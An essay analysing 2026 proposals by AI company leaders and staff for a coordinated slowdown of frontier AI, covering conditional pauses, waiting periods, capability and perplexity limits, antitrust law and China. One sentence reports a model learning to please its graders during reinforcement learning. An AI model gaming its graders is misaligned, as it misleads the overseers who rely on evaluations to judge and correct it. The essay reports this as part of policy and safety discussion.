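At Davos in January, Hassabis and Amodei both spoke in favour of a pause that included every competitor. In June, Anthropic called for a global agreement to pause or slow frontier development temporarily, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

These statements don't require the companies to do anything until everyone else stops, and if each company waits for the others, none of them will stop. How to get them to stop together depends on what they want.

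| What a company would prefer | What would get it to stop |
|---|---|
| To stop, as long as the others do | A way to see that the others have stopped |
| To carry on while the others stop, though it would rather everyone stopped than nobody did | A penalty for carrying on |
| To race, whatever the others do | A law it can't refuse |

Hassabis and Amodei say they are in the first position. The second is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios described the labs' situation in July. Karnofsky rejects that description because he thinks at least some companies are in the third.

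A more useful promise would list the companies that had to join, what work would stop, when it would stop and who would inspect. It would take effect once every company on the list had signed. Many treaties similarly come into force only when enough countries have ratified them. None of the leaders' statements has this form.

It would also help if a promise to stop required fewer companies to join. If every company has to join, any one of them can block the promise by refusing. A promise that took effect once the three or four leading developers had signed would leave some competitors free to continue, but it could be worth making if those competitors were far enough behind.

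Anthropic's policy already contains one conditional promise, to match its competitors' safety if they are all careful. But Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether they are, and without that information it can't respond to their caution.

### The proposals of 2026

Since July, employees and leaders of the AI companies have made four main proposals for slowing down together.

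| Proposal | Promised now | What has to wait | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | The US government and other countries would develop the tools for a slowdown | The tools would have to include a method |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Anthropic gives outside evaluators the access its employees have | Democratic countries' companies agree on standards and limits, then governments approach China | Evaluators inside each company; no settled method for China |
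| Amodei's speed limit, November | Anthropic waits 14 days before a new frontier model helps improve later ones | A law requires 60 to 90 days | Evaluators inside each company, which the law would also require |
| OpenAI's capability limits, November | OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it | Companies agree on the limits and on the safeguards needed to pass them | OpenAI names no outside inspector |

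The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks for the least. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

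The letter making this modest request had 1,224 signatures by the day after it appeared, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. By an early count, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noticed that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, was conspicuously missing. If its staff's silence reflects its leaders' views, xAI might be the hardest company to bring into a joint slowdown.

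Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter was still too soft. He said that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of disaster, somebody would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures and oversight would help much once AI was substantially improving itself.

Amodei's September plan goes further because Anthropic began the first of its three steps alone. He calls outside evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He says the steps don't have to happen strictly in order.

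Amodei's November proposal would put a speed limit in federal law. The limit is one of five principles, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, and a broader power to control the pace of frontier AI development. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants the law to set minimum requirements, so that states can pass stricter ones, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence even if they comply with the law.

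A waiting period limits how quickly AI can improve itself. Even if building each new model took no time, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six rounds of improvement a year. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow about 26. Either limit would matter more if AI shortened the time it takes to build a frontier model, which is now months. Congress would have to decide whether the wait covered older models.

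OpenAI's proposal would limit how capable AI becomes, not how fast it gets there. Altman and Brockman want the limits to apply even to a perfectly aligned superintelligence. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

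### Can perplexity show when to stop?

Companies that agree on limits need a way to measure how close they are to reaching them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers would agree on a perplexity limit and not pass it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone.

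To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's private code at the time of GPT-3.5, and began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from about 37% to 47%.

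This kind of limit would be much clearer than most of the companies' exit conditions, because nobody would have to judge whether a model was dangerous. It would also cover improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee, posting as Tenobrus, who prefers it to a computing limit because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. But it is hard to know where to set the limit. Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

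Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. He cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index because of their training after pretraining. Kaplan warns that replacing pretraining with more reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic also found Mythos Preview learning to please its graders during reinforcement learning.

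OpenAI's own figures support Kaplan's first objection. Mowshowitz notes that they show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. If companies had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could still have made most of the progress it made up to late 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured perplexity may have distorted the curve, and OpenAI admits that its test used only a small amount of text.

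Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit would slow progress in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to them, especially since companies would put more effort into other kinds of training if they couldn't improve pretraining.

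Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model trained never to write the letter Z. It would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity on normal English would be infinite and it would pass any minimum the rules set. Inspectors would easily catch this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

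A limit would also let unused progress build up. Companies could keep discovering better methods without applying them, then advance very quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost any slowdown has this problem. Under Amodei's waiting period, for instance, a company would have a powerful new model ready to use before the wait ended.

They still think a limit on perplexity would help if a reasonable third party enforced it, and they would prefer one that also restricted the development of better pretraining methods. They think a third party could easily create a shared test, which would address Kaplan's complaint that each company measures its models on different code. His other objections show that perplexity shouldn't be the only limit, but if Ivanov's estimate held, companies would have about twice as long for safety work between one level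 of capability and the next.

In December, Pachocki told MIT Technology Review that "we must establish a stopping point". OpenAI has published its scores, which helps competitors judge how far ahead it is, but it has not promised to stop at any of them.

### Competition law and China

Even if AI companies all wanted to slow down, the law might not allow them to agree to do so. US competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output or hold back products, because such agreements usually harm customers. Wanting to protect the public may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, even though the society argued that low bids would endanger the public.

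Amodei expects companies to need the government's help with this, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, also foresaw antitrust problems. Each company may adopt a limit on its own, but if the companies negotiate it first, a court might treat them as a cartel. A law imposing the limit would avoid this problem. Altman hopes to build on the White House accord, in which the companies agreed to set standards and best practices for safety, but the accord isn't a law, so it may not protect them from antitrust claims.

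An agreement among American companies would still leave out China. Dean Ball of OpenAI thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first, and that the two could bring in the countries they influence. The two governments have taken a small step by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Agreeing on a slowdown would be much harder, since each would need to know what the other's developers were doing inside their data centres. Christiano thought an effective worldwide pause would also have to restrict the production of some computing hardware.

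Amodei wants to negotiate with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips. The restrictions give American companies more time to be careful, but they may also make China less willing to accept a deal that preserves the American lead. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions without waiting for China.

How long this would delay dangerous models depends on the size of the American lead, which Amodei puts at 6–12 months at most. Suppose it is nine months, and Chinese developers continue at full speed. If American companies stopped completely, China would catch up in nine months. If they went at half speed, it would take 18. In both cases, the world's first dangerous models would arrive at most nine months later than they otherwise would have. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers rely on copying American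 models, because they would then slow down too. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but by his own figures the United States could gain that much only with a longer lead or China's cooperation.
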